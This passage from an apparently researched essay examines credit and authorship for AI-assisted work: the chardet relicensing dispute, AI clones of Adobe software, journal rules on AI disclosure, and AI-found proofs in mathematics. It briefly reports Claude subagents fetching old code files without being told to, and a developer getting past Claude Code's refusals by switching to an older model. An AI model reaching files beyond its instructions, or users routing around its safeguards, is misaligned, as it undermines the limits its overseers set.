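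This works only if a court can tell what the artist did, which a finished image may not show. Cao's test also depends on a person's reasons, which the company could invent afterwards. In January 2025, the AI company Invoke obtained a registration for an image called "A Single Piece of American Cheese", which the Office had initially refused. Invoke's chief executive had built the picture from about 35 separately generated pieces, and Invoke submitted a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the pieces. Few applicants would do this much for an ordinary illustration, so token contributions are probably most common in cheap work that nobody expects to defend in court.

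### The chardet dispute

Disputes over the same rules have been more complicated in software, because programmers also use copyright to make others share code. Under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), anyone may use and modify a program, but people who distribute modified versions must offer them under the same licence, a kind of condition programmers call copyleft. The MIT licence is permissive, meaning that it lets people do almost anything with the code, including selling it in a closed-source product, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

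Chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text, is downloaded more than 130 million times a month. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from Mozilla's code in 2006 and released it under the LGPL. He left the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over the following year. Chardet was a candidate for Python's standard library in 2015, but its licence ruled it out. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard saying in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could.

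On March 2, 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which he had written in five days with Anthropic's Claude. It kept the name and the programming interface but came with an MIT licence. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) reports that the new version was 41 times faster than version 6.0.0 and 2.3 percentage points more accurate on 2,179 test files.

Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and argued that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because he had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Pilgrim added that using a "fancy code generator" gave Blanchard no extra rights.

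### Clean rooms, and a model that knows the old code

Copyright protects the way someone wrote a program but not what the program does, so anyone may write a new program that does the same job. To prove infringement, the owner must show that the defendant had access to the original and that protected parts of the two programs are substantially similar.

A clean-room rewrite rules out access by splitting the work between two teams. One team studies the original program and describes what it does. The other, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. Compaq used this method in the early 1980s to recreate the basic software of IBM's personal computer. The law doesn't require a clean room, but using one makes a copyright lawsuit much easier to defend against.

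In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard concedes that his process only approximated a clean-room rewrite. He wrote the specification after working on the old code for more than a decade. Claude started from an empty folder, with instructions not to use LGPL code, but its training data included chardet. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old version from memory, it explained the design in detail but left out several components and made up names for three internal states.

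Claude also read parts of the old code during the project. Blanchard told it to consult three files that were almost entirely his own work. Later, its subagents (helper processes that Claude starts for smaller tasks) fetched two more files without being told to. One of them, 567 lines long, contained design patterns from Mozilla's original. By then Claude had written the new detection engine, and Blanchard says the subagents were only checking how the old interface behaved.

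The lawyer Heather Meeker thinks AI can help with clean-room work by acting as a neutral party between the people who know the old code and the new program. In *The Chardet Controversy*, she calls this one of the more conscientious efforts she has seen. But a model is neutral only if it hasn't been exposed to the original code, and a popular open-source library is the kind of code models are trained on.

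Since Blanchard can't deny access, his defence depends on similarity. He compared versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The average similarity score can be low even when important code is unchanged. Version 6.0.0 averaged only 3.3% against its predecessor because Blanchard had added so much new material, but he accepts that the LGPL still applied because the detection code hadn't changed. The highest score does reflect unchanged code like this, so version 7.0.0's highest score of 1.3% is more useful than its average. It came from three short matches, such as lines that import other code. A second tool found one file that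 was 59% similar, but it was a three-line file of a kind that most Python packages contain.

Corbet points out that if a model translated chardet into the programming language Lisp, any such tool would give a very low similarity score, but most people would still say that the new code came from the old. US courts try to deal with this problem by comparing the structure of two programs as well as their text. They first set aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires, then compare what remains.

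Blanchard's stronger evidence is therefore about structure. The old versions ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own score. The new one passes the text through 12 stages in order, and each stage either gives an answer or narrows the list of candidates. He also shows that detectors from Google and Mozilla, written independently of chardet, use many of the same techniques, which suggests that the task requires them. He wrote the analysis in his own defence, so it would help if someone else repeated it, and he has published all the transcripts.

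Most of the licensing experts who have commented lean towards his view. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current LGPL, said nobody had identified any protected material from earlier versions in the new one (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meeker thinks he is probably right. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy is more cautious. Posting as bkuhn, he said his organisation would analyse the case and publish the results, and that commercial users should meanwhile call their lawyers. There is no sign so far of a lawsuit, and the new licence terms remain in place.

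### A licence with nothing to rest on

In a Fedora mailing-list discussion started by Beasley (2026), Fontana instead questioned the use of the MIT licence for code that was almost entirely AI-generated. A licence is permission from a copyright owner. If the human authorship requirement means that nobody owns the code, nobody needs permission to use it, and Blanchard can't make anyone keep his copyright notice.

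Blanchard responded by switching to 0BSD, a licence that doesn't even require a copyright notice. The project's release notes, chardet (2026), date the change to March 24. He gave up little by switching, because he already wanted people to use the code freely.

His two legal positions are still in tension. He stresses that Claude made the implementation choices, so they didn't come from his memory and version 7.0.0 is independent of the old code. But to claim copyright in the new version, he would have to stress how much he shaped it himself. He told Pilgrim he was "deeply involved in designing, reviewing, and iterating on every aspect of it", and the greater his involvement, the stronger Pilgrim's point about his exposure to the old code.

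A project that wants copyleft would have much more to lose. Its licence can force people to share their changes only if somebody holds copyright in the code. If a developer has AI write a new program and releases it under the LGPL, a company might be free to distribute a modified version without sharing its source code. AI therefore weakens copyleft by making old copyleft code easy to replace and by leaving new code without a copyright owner.

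The dispute also shows that the usual records of programming credit work badly for code written with AI. Git, the tool that most programmers use to track changes, can list who last changed each line. For version 7.0.0, it lists Blanchard for all 3,931 lines and Pilgrim for none, though Blanchard says he didn't write the code by hand. Release notes for later versions credit some changes to "Dan Blanchard via Claude", which is much more informative because it tells users that he used AI.

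### Clones of commercial software

Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to build free, open-source imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop and Premiere, which he released in October 2026. TechSpot's *Software is over* reports that he was frustrated with cancellation fees. His company, ArtCraft, has since extended the project to Microsoft Office. Thomas describes the programs as very early versions, and critics have pointed out many missing features.

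ArtCraft says it worked from public specifications and from watching how Adobe's software behaves. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) notes that nobody outside the company has confirmed this or knows how much of the code Claude wrote. If ArtCraft's account is true, the company has a better answer than Blanchard does to a claim that it copied code. Adobe keeps its source code secret, so a model is much less likely to have trained on it. Adobe could still object to how closely ArtCraft's programs imitate its screens and menus.

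Video game fans use a more direct method called decompilation, which works backwards from the finished game to something like its source code. This used to take volunteers months or years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that AI now does it trivially, and that a site where volunteers tracked their progress is closing as a result. Decompilation isn't a clean-room method, because whoever writes the new code works directly from the old program. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also describes "bad actors" abusing the work that volunteers shared openly.

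Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* argues that such tools make copyright in commercial software moot. That goes too far for now, because an unfinished imitation of Photoshop hasn't replaced Photoshop, and companies also rely on trademarks, online services and customers' habits. The article also describes reports that Claude Code began refusing some reverse-engineering tasks around the end of October. One developer got around the refusals by switching to an older model.

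### Fair competition or a way to strip authors

Defenders of these rewrites say copyright was never supposed to stop anyone from building a competing product. The open-source movement began by reimplementing Unix, a commercial operating system. Blanchard says AI only made an old legal method cheap enough for one person to use. Chardet's users got a faster library without doing anything, from a maintainer who had worked on chardet in his spare time for 12 years. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* points out that many of his angriest critics had used that work for a decade without contributing.

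The opposing argument is that easy rewriting deprives open-source authors of what they get instead of money, which is credit or a promise that others will share improvements. Even a legal rewrite can remove both while keeping everything useful that they figured out. Visual artists face a similar problem, because they are owed nothing if AI can produce a substitute that is different enough from their work. In July 2026 a judge dismissed, for now, a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers derived from his work. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that he hadn't shown substantial similarity.

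Both arguments are partly right, and the cost of rewriting determines which matters more. Suppose that complying with the LGPL would cost a company $20,000, mostly in legal advice and extra engineering. If a rewrite would take a programmer six months and cost $90,000, the company complies, but if AI cuts that cost to $4,000, it rewrites the library and the author loses the credit and any shared improvements. The law is the same in both cases, but the licence used to work partly because rewriting was expensive.

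Meeker doubts that rewriting code only to avoid copyleft is usually worth it, because the company then has to maintain its own version. If maintenance costs $10,000 a year, the company in the example would have spent $24,000 after two years and would have done better to comply. This is a good reason to expect fewer rewrites than people fear, unless AI also makes maintenance cheap. Rewriting also affects safety, because if a hundred companies each keep a private version of a library, fewer people will look for bugs in each one.

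Blanchard's openness brought him a lot of criticism. Corbet thinks that releasing the same code under a new name would have drawn far less, and Blanchard agrees. He kept the old name so that users would get the improvements automatically, but this also gave his version the trust that Pilgrim and later contributors had built up. A developer watching the dispute might conclude that it is safer to rewrite quietly and publish no transcripts.

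Asahi Linux, which adapts the Linux operating system to Apple's computers, announced in November 2026 that it was moving from the MIT licence to the GPL, a stricter copyleft licence. *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), a report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, says that makers of commercial clones had published work based on Asahi's code without credit, or had used AI to rewrite the code and hide where it came from. The report says the MIT licence allowed this, but that seems wrong for the uncredited copies, since the licence requires copiers to keep the copyright notice. The GPL gives Asahi a stronger claim against anyone who copies its code into a closed product. It may not help much against a thorough AI rewrite, because Asahi would have to notice the borrowing and prove that enough of its own code remained in the rewrite.

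## Scientific journals: the ban on AI authors and the duty to disclose

Scientific journals have to settle who counts as an author before they publish a paper, whereas courts decide who created a program or a picture only when someone sues. Journals rely almost entirely on what authors tell them. In 2023, leading editors' organisations decided that an AI system can't be an author. Most leading journals now also require authors to disclose help from AI, but in most fields only a small minority of authors do.

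### What authors get and what they owe

Journals seldom pay scientists for their papers. But universities and funders look at publications when deciding on jobs, promotions and grants, so being named as an author can be worth far more than a fee. In return, the authors are responsible for the paper. If another laboratory can't reproduce the result, or a reader notices that two columns of data were swapped, the authors have to find out what happened and correct any error.

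The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) ties the credit to the responsibility. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* has four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
2. drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
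3. final approval of the published version
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

People who only raised the money, supervised the group or polished the English belong in the acknowledgments.

A postdoc who suggested the hypothesis, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft would easily meet the first two criteria, but a model that did the same work would still fail the last two. *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*, guidance from the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME), makes this argument and adds that a chatbot has no legal standing to sign a conflict-of-interest statement. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, points out that a chatbot can't manage copyright and licence agreements either. Journals exclude AI because it can't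 take responsibility, however much it contributed. Patent law, by contrast, bases inventorship on who had the idea.

In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) describes the philosopher Neil Levy's objection that in large collaborations, often no human can answer for the whole paper either. A statistician on a genetics paper with 200 authors may know nothing about how the laboratory stored its samples. Mirończuk replies that each person only has to answer for their own contribution, and that a model can't do even this because it can't understand or defend a claim. This reply looks weaker now that models can defend a proof at length. A more practical reason for the ban is that nobody can discipline a model or cut off its grant when its paper turns out to be wrong.

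The ban also makes credit stripping possible. ICMJE says the postdoc who analyses the data should get the chance to help draft and approve the paper, and so to become an author. If a model does the analysis instead, fewer authors share the credit. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, gives a faint hint of this. It reports an average of 8.39 authors on submissions that disclosed AI use and 8.90 on the rest, though many other things could explain such a small difference.

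### The current rules

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Authors must say in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI. They disclose help with writing in the acknowledgments and help with data or figures in the methods. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, a journal may treat nondisclosure as misconduct "in some circumstances". ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* extends the duty to reviewers and editors, who should also name the tool and its purpose.

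COPE likewise requires authors to disclose their use of AI in the methods or a similar section. Its 2025 retraction guidelines list undisclosed AI use as a form of misrepresentation that justifies retracting a paper, Library Learning Space (2025) reports.

arXiv, the site where many physicists and mathematicians post papers before peer review, announced its policy in January 2023. Authors must report significant use of generative AI and may not list it as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them.

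SIGCOMM, a large conference on computer networks, follows the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which lets authors use AI to create text, code or data if they fully disclose it, but doesn't let them name it as an author. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) looked at 65 top computer science conferences and found that 35 had AI disclosure policies, 21 of which draw on the ACM's. None of the four major computing societies tells authors what details to disclose.

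A few journals don't require authors to disclose AI use. Turner (2026) reports in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* is one of them, although authors who use AI to conduct the research must still describe that in the methods.

### How many authors disclose

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) journals from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23% of the 2024 abstracts. It also wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 manuscripts from before ChatGPT, or 0.22%. At that rate, about 20 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be mistakes. The detector can't distinguish between abstracts that AI wrote, translated or just edited.

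*AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25% of authors who used AI disclosed it, even though the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires disclosure.

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, used a different detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 195, only six of which disclosed AI help with writing. But before chatbots were common, it had flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles. If its false-alarm rate averaged 1%, about 70 of the 195 would have been wrongly flagged, and still only about 5% of the rest would have disclosed AI help. The detector did not flag nine articles that disclosed AI use, so it may miss many cases, or those authors may have used AI only lightly.

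The largest study is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025). He and Bu counted adjectives in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from 5,114 leading journals, then estimated what mixture of human and AI writing would produce those frequencies. This method can estimate the share of AI writing in a group of papers but can't identify any single paper as AI-written. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI help with writing. By early 2025, the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43%, and they estimated that about 40 papers used AI for each one that disclosed it.

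| Study | How it detected AI | Estimated use | Users who disclosed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evanko and Di Natale | Pangram's detector, on abstracts | 23% in 2024 | Under 25% | 0.22% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Originality.AI, on full articles | 11.3% in March 2025 | 3.1% of all flagged articles | 0% to 2.2%, depending on the month |
| He and Bu | Word frequencies in abstracts | About 17% in early 2025 | About 2.5% | Unknown |

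He and Bu probably missed some disclosures, because they searched only the methods and acknowledgments, and the publisher Elsevier asks for a separate declaration. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counted disclosure statements anywhere outside the reference list and found them in 1.1% of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025, mostly from one publisher. Even the 2025 figure is far below any estimate of AI use. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that a Nanyang Technological University researcher found an AI-written passage in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers he analysed.

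Journal policies don't seem to have made much difference to how much authors use AI. He and Bu found that AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and they published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, which is roughly what we'd expect if policies had no effect on disclosure either. Some policies may have been too new for any effect to show up in the data.

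Journals get somewhat more disclosure when they ask every author directly at submission. AlFayyad and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report a rate of 2.7% across 82,829 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. The rate was 4.1% for submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, but Wolfrath and colleagues found a statement about AI writing in only 0.2% of the articles that journal published. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of use, but readers probably see far fewer disclosures than editors do.

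Machine learning researchers disclose AI use much more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference that encouraged authors to include a separate section on their use of AI. But 95 unrelated papers contained an identical statement, which said that the model had only polished the language. An AI detector flagged this statement as AI-generated.

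For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new preprints in two areas of mathematics during one week in September 2026. About 35% reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and 56% did not mention AI. De Bie could not tell how many of that 56% had involved AI, so he emailed all their authors to ask for a statement. He also reports that the publisher Springer plans to require AI statements for new submissions by the end of the year.

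Some researchers don't disclose their use of AI because they are confused about the rules. In an Oxford University Press survey, 74% of researchers were unclear about when they should disclose it (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*).

### When hiding AI is worth it

By the earlier formula, an author does better by concealing AI use when the chance of discovery is below (R − D)/(R + F). Suppose a published paper is worth R = 100 to its author. Disclosing AI use makes reviewers a little more suspicious, so an honest submission is worth D = 95. Discovery leads to a retraction and a damaged reputation, a loss of F = 200. The threshold is then 5/300, or about 1.7%.

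That is a low threshold, so even weak enforcement should persuade most authors to disclose. At least three-quarters of the AI users at AACR journals didn't, probably because they thought nobody would check, expected a much larger penalty for disclosing or didn't understand the rule. They had little to fear from a detector unless editors acted on its results.

If journals did act, they wouldn't need harsh penalties. When the only penalty for hiding AI use is rejection of the paper (F = 0), disclosure is the better choice once the chance of getting caught exceeds 5%. A journal that screened every manuscript and caught one in ten authors who hid their AI use would exceed that threshold.

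Such a journal would also accuse some innocent people. With a false-alarm rate of 0.22%, it would flag 22 of every 10,000 manuscripts written without AI, and with a rate of 2.2% it would flag 220. An editor could reasonably ask the flagged authors for an explanation but shouldn't reject their papers on this evidence alone. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a disclosure statement can protect authors because it puts their use of AI on record before anyone accuses them.

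The formula gives a worse result for uses that leave no trace in the text. Turner notes that a detector can't show whether someone got an argument from a model and then wrote every sentence themselves. The chance of discovery is close to zero, and disclosure may hurt the author more. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested how AI reviewers respond to different statements about AI use. It found no penalty for disclosing AI assistance, but some of the reviewers marked papers down for disclosing that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all of them did so when the disclosure was that AI had done all the work. Human reviewers may react differently.

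Authors therefore have the strongest reason to hide the uses that readers most need to know about. At ICLR, 96.5% of disclosures mentioned editing the paper and only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the use that researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey most wanted disclosed. Some of that gap must exist because editing is much more common.

### Telling reviewers where to look

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped choose papers for SODA 2027, a top conference on algorithms that received about 50% more submissions than expected. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) reports that at least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. One got good scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance, since SODA reviewers only have to read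 the first ten pages. The team behind another submission admitted that they had never read it themselves. They were testing whether an AI-generated paper could get past human referees, and planned to train their model on the feedback.

SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer found its rule too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it were rarely punished, and only a few of those who disclosed honestly gave enough detail to help a reviewer. He wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure as soon as possible.

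For De Bie, that detail could include the model's name, the sections, theorems or lemmas it worked on, and whether authors used it to explore ideas, prove results or check them. Authors would also disclose any money or early access from AI companies. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest sorting tasks by how strongly researchers want to know whether AI was used for them. In their survey of 109 computer scientists, generating synthetic data scored 4.02 out of 5 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, so disclosure would be mandatory for both. It would be optional for editing or formatting references.

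Detailed disclosure would mainly change where a referee spends time. If authors disclose that a model wrote the argument for Lemma 6 of a 40-page proof, a referee with one free day can start there and look for the kind of mistake models make, such as applying a theorem where its conditions don't hold. If the authors say only that they "used AI", the referee has to be equally suspicious of all 40 pages. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) adds that such a vague statement can make authors seem to give up more intellectual credit than they should, so being specific helps them too.

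None of this stops a dishonest author from lying. Turner argues that honest authors have to explain themselves while dishonest ones leave the box empty. This is a serious problem if nobody checks compliance. But a detailed rule would at least let a conference reject a paper quickly once its authors admit, as Kretschmer's did, that they never read it.

### Asking authors to defend their claims

Mirończuk argues that responsible authors need *authorial warrant*, the capacity to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of the paper. He thinks whether they have it is the most important question, and that even complete and honest disclosure doesn't answer it. An author could truthfully report that a model chose the statistical test and still not know why it was the right one.

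He distinguishes two kinds of delegation. Routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, doesn't normally affect what the paper claims. Cognitive delegation means using a model's output to decide what to claim or how to support it. The same request can be either. A biologist who asks for twenty papers on a protein, reads them all and searches for others has delegated a routine task. If she treats the twenty as the whole literature and concludes that nobody has tested her idea, the model's output has shaped one of her claims.

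It is fine for an author to delegate cognitive work to AI if they check the result in a way that suits the task. Checking code means running tests and comparing the output with known data, while checking an interpretation means considering alternatives. The author doesn't need to be able to produce the work from scratch.

Under this approach, a reviewer would question the authors instead of trying to judge from a disclosure form whether they are responsible. The reviewer would ask why they chose this test over another, or what would change if they dropped an assumption, and would ask them to narrow or remove any claim they couldn't justify. Mirończuk also suggests questioning authors live, without access to a model. He accepts that nobody has yet tested whether these methods work.

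Journals review papers in writing, so an author who doesn't understand a method can have a model write the reply. Live questions would work much better, and a PhD examiner can ask them easily, but at a journal they would take time and would identify authors and referees who are meant to be anonymous. A journal could perhaps save them for papers in which AI supplied a central claim, but it would need detailed disclosure to identify those papers. That need seems the best reason to adopt both proposals together.

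*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) also describes reviewers who submit model-written criticisms they don't understand well enough to defend. ICML, another large AI conference, banned AI from reviewing on one of its two tracks in 2026. It used hidden prompts to identify reviewers who broke the ban, then rejected hundreds of submissions linked to reviews that appeared to violate it. This shows that an institution can choose to raise the chance of catching violations. But Ye points out that detecting AI in a review does little to show whether the reviewer understood the criticism. AACR's ban on AI in reviewing reduced detections for one quarter, after which they began to rise again.

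### Who answers for an error?

Journals wrote their rules for authors who get some help from AI. Recent projects show how well those rules work when AI does much more.

In February 2026, the physicists Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, together with Kevin Weil of OpenAI, posted *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a certain way. Physicists had often assumed that one kind of gluon amplitude was always zero. The team worked out cases with up to six gluons by hand and got very complicated expressions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the team checked the result with standard methods.

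The five authors are responsible for any error in the paper. They seem well placed to take that responsibility, because they chose the problem, calculated the first cases and can defend the formula without relying on the model. They also disclosed where the formula came from. Their claim to authorship would be much weaker if it depended on who first thought of the key formula, as inventorship roughly does for patents. Some of them work for OpenAI, which benefits when its models make discoveries, so this is also the kind of paper for which De Bie wants authors to disclose company ties.

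Agents4Science, a conference organised at Stanford in 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring papers to list an AI system as first author, as He and Bu mention. AI systems also reviewed the papers. This removes the disclosure penalty, because using AI is a condition of entry, but it may give researchers who did most of the work a reason to exaggerate the AI's part. The AI system can't answer for an error, so that responsibility falls to the people who ran it and submitted the paper. Readers can easily find them if they are also listed as authors, but a human co-author who let the system work alone may have no better idea than the reader of what went wrong.

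On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

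A journal that follows ICMJE or COPE rules couldn't publish the paper under Claude's name. If Anthropic named its researchers instead, they could approve the text and answer for it, but ICMJE also requires a substantial contribution to conceiving the work or analysing the data. If confirming a finished proof doesn't count and nobody did more than that, the paper has no eligible author, much as the chemist's molecule might have no inventor. The researchers would then have a reason to overstate what they did. Signing the paper as Claude removes that reason, and no person takes credit for an argument they didn't find.

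Claude's signature makes responsibility for the paper harder to trace. Proof checkers have checked the logic, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. Dropping one condition from a definition could turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the checker would still accept the proof. Anthropic answers for the paper as a company, but readers can't tell from Claude's signature which person compared the formal statement with the original question. The acknowledgments could name that person without calling them an author.

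## Mathematics in 2026: AI proofs and the people whose work they used

Once a proof checker has accepted a proof, mathematicians can rely on it without knowing who or what found it. They still care who did, because credit for theorems affects who gets jobs, grants and medals. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous problems in the field, and mathematicians complained several times that AI companies had built on human ideas without proper credit.

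### How mathematicians get credit

Copyright covers the wording of a proof but not its ideas, and patents don't cover pure mathematics, so mathematicians have no legal right to payment when other people use their methods. Instead, mostly by custom, they receive citations, prizes and credit for being first.

Priority is credit for proving a result first. It normally goes to whoever makes a proof public first, although people who finish independently at about the same time often share it. Someone who finishes a month late may get very little credit for years of work. Citation credits the ideas behind a proof. Authors cite the papers they relied on, and referees and colleagues complain if one is missing.

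Prizes tend to go to people who finish famous problems. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász writes that solving a well-known 100-year-old problem has been the pinnacle of a career and almost guaranteed a place in a top journal. Many of his colleagues saw building theories as only a means to that end. The inventor of a method can therefore get less credit than the person who uses it to finish a proof. This mattered less when finishing a proof took years, because the inventor usually had a long head start.

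### A new approach to Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether some tiny part of the fluid can speed up without limit in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

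Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the solution to two researchers in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most others in the area used computer simulations to find a likely blow-up, then proved that the simulation's errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that does not use computers in his 2021 dissertation. It adds infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that their sum blows up.

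The equations include a term for an outside force on the fluid, such as gravity or the push of a propeller, and each layer needs its own force. The difficulty is that the infinite sum of these forces may not be smooth, even if each one is. By 2023 the pair had found a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, but the force was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions. The remaining problem was to find layers whose combined force was smooth.

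This route was unusual. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blow-up could happen. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

### Two teams finish within days

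Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year extending the Madrid approach with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that they worked privately, without official backing from either employer. According to Buckmaster, they had a blow-up result for the Euler equations on August 15 and a version checked in the proof language Lean on August 22. He called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two began turning the argument into papers that people could follow.

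OpenAI started work on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, produced a Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

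By September 3, Buckmaster had heard that word of his progress had reached OpenAI, and he contacted a mathematician there. The company asked for details and offered him computing resources. On September 6 he spoke to Bubeck by phone. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result that would acknowledge that the company's model had solved the problem. He also says Bubeck wanted to leave out Alpöge because Alpöge worked for a competitor, and that when he threatened to go to the press, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" The Pioneer notes that the participants' accounts of their private conversations differ.

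If Buckmaster's account is right, the offer would have made him an author of a proof he hadn't found and left Alpöge off for a reason unrelated to mathematics. A company with an AI-generated drug has a similar motive to look for a human to name, but its patent depends on having one. OpenAI didn't need a human author to establish that its proof was correct, but Buckmaster could offer it a respected name and an end to the argument over who came first.

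Just before midnight on September 7, Buckmaster posted the pair's results with a statement about the call. OpenAI announced its own proof about 12 hours later. At first it held only a press call, while The Next Web pointed out that anyone could already check the pair's preprints in Lean. OpenAI later published its paper and Lean code. OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the Euler result and has offered to say so in a joint announcement, but it claims priority for Navier–Stokes.

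The pair had posted the Euler result first, so OpenAI's offer gave up only what the public record already showed. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reads too much into this when it suggests that a company wouldn't normally make such an offer if it thought the allegations against it were baseless.

### What OpenAI could have learned from the pair

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster wanted to know whether OpenAI's new model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He said he didn't know and was "not accusing anyone of anything". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports OpenAI's answers over the next few days.

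| Date | OpenAI's answer | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| September 6, by Buckmaster's account | The model didn't look up user data | Whether it had trained on the drafts |
| September 8, blog post | Nobody accessed specific user data, but the company "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use helped improve its models | Indirect influence through training |
| September 9, to *The New York Times* | It is "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months influenced the system in any way | Older prompts, and any that Alpöge entered |

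The last answer covers the most valuable material, since the breakthrough came on August 15. But OpenAI changed its answer from "cannot rule out" to "impossible" in about a day, and nobody outside the company can inspect its training process to check which is right. Its usual data policy doesn't settle the question either. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of having their conversations used for training.

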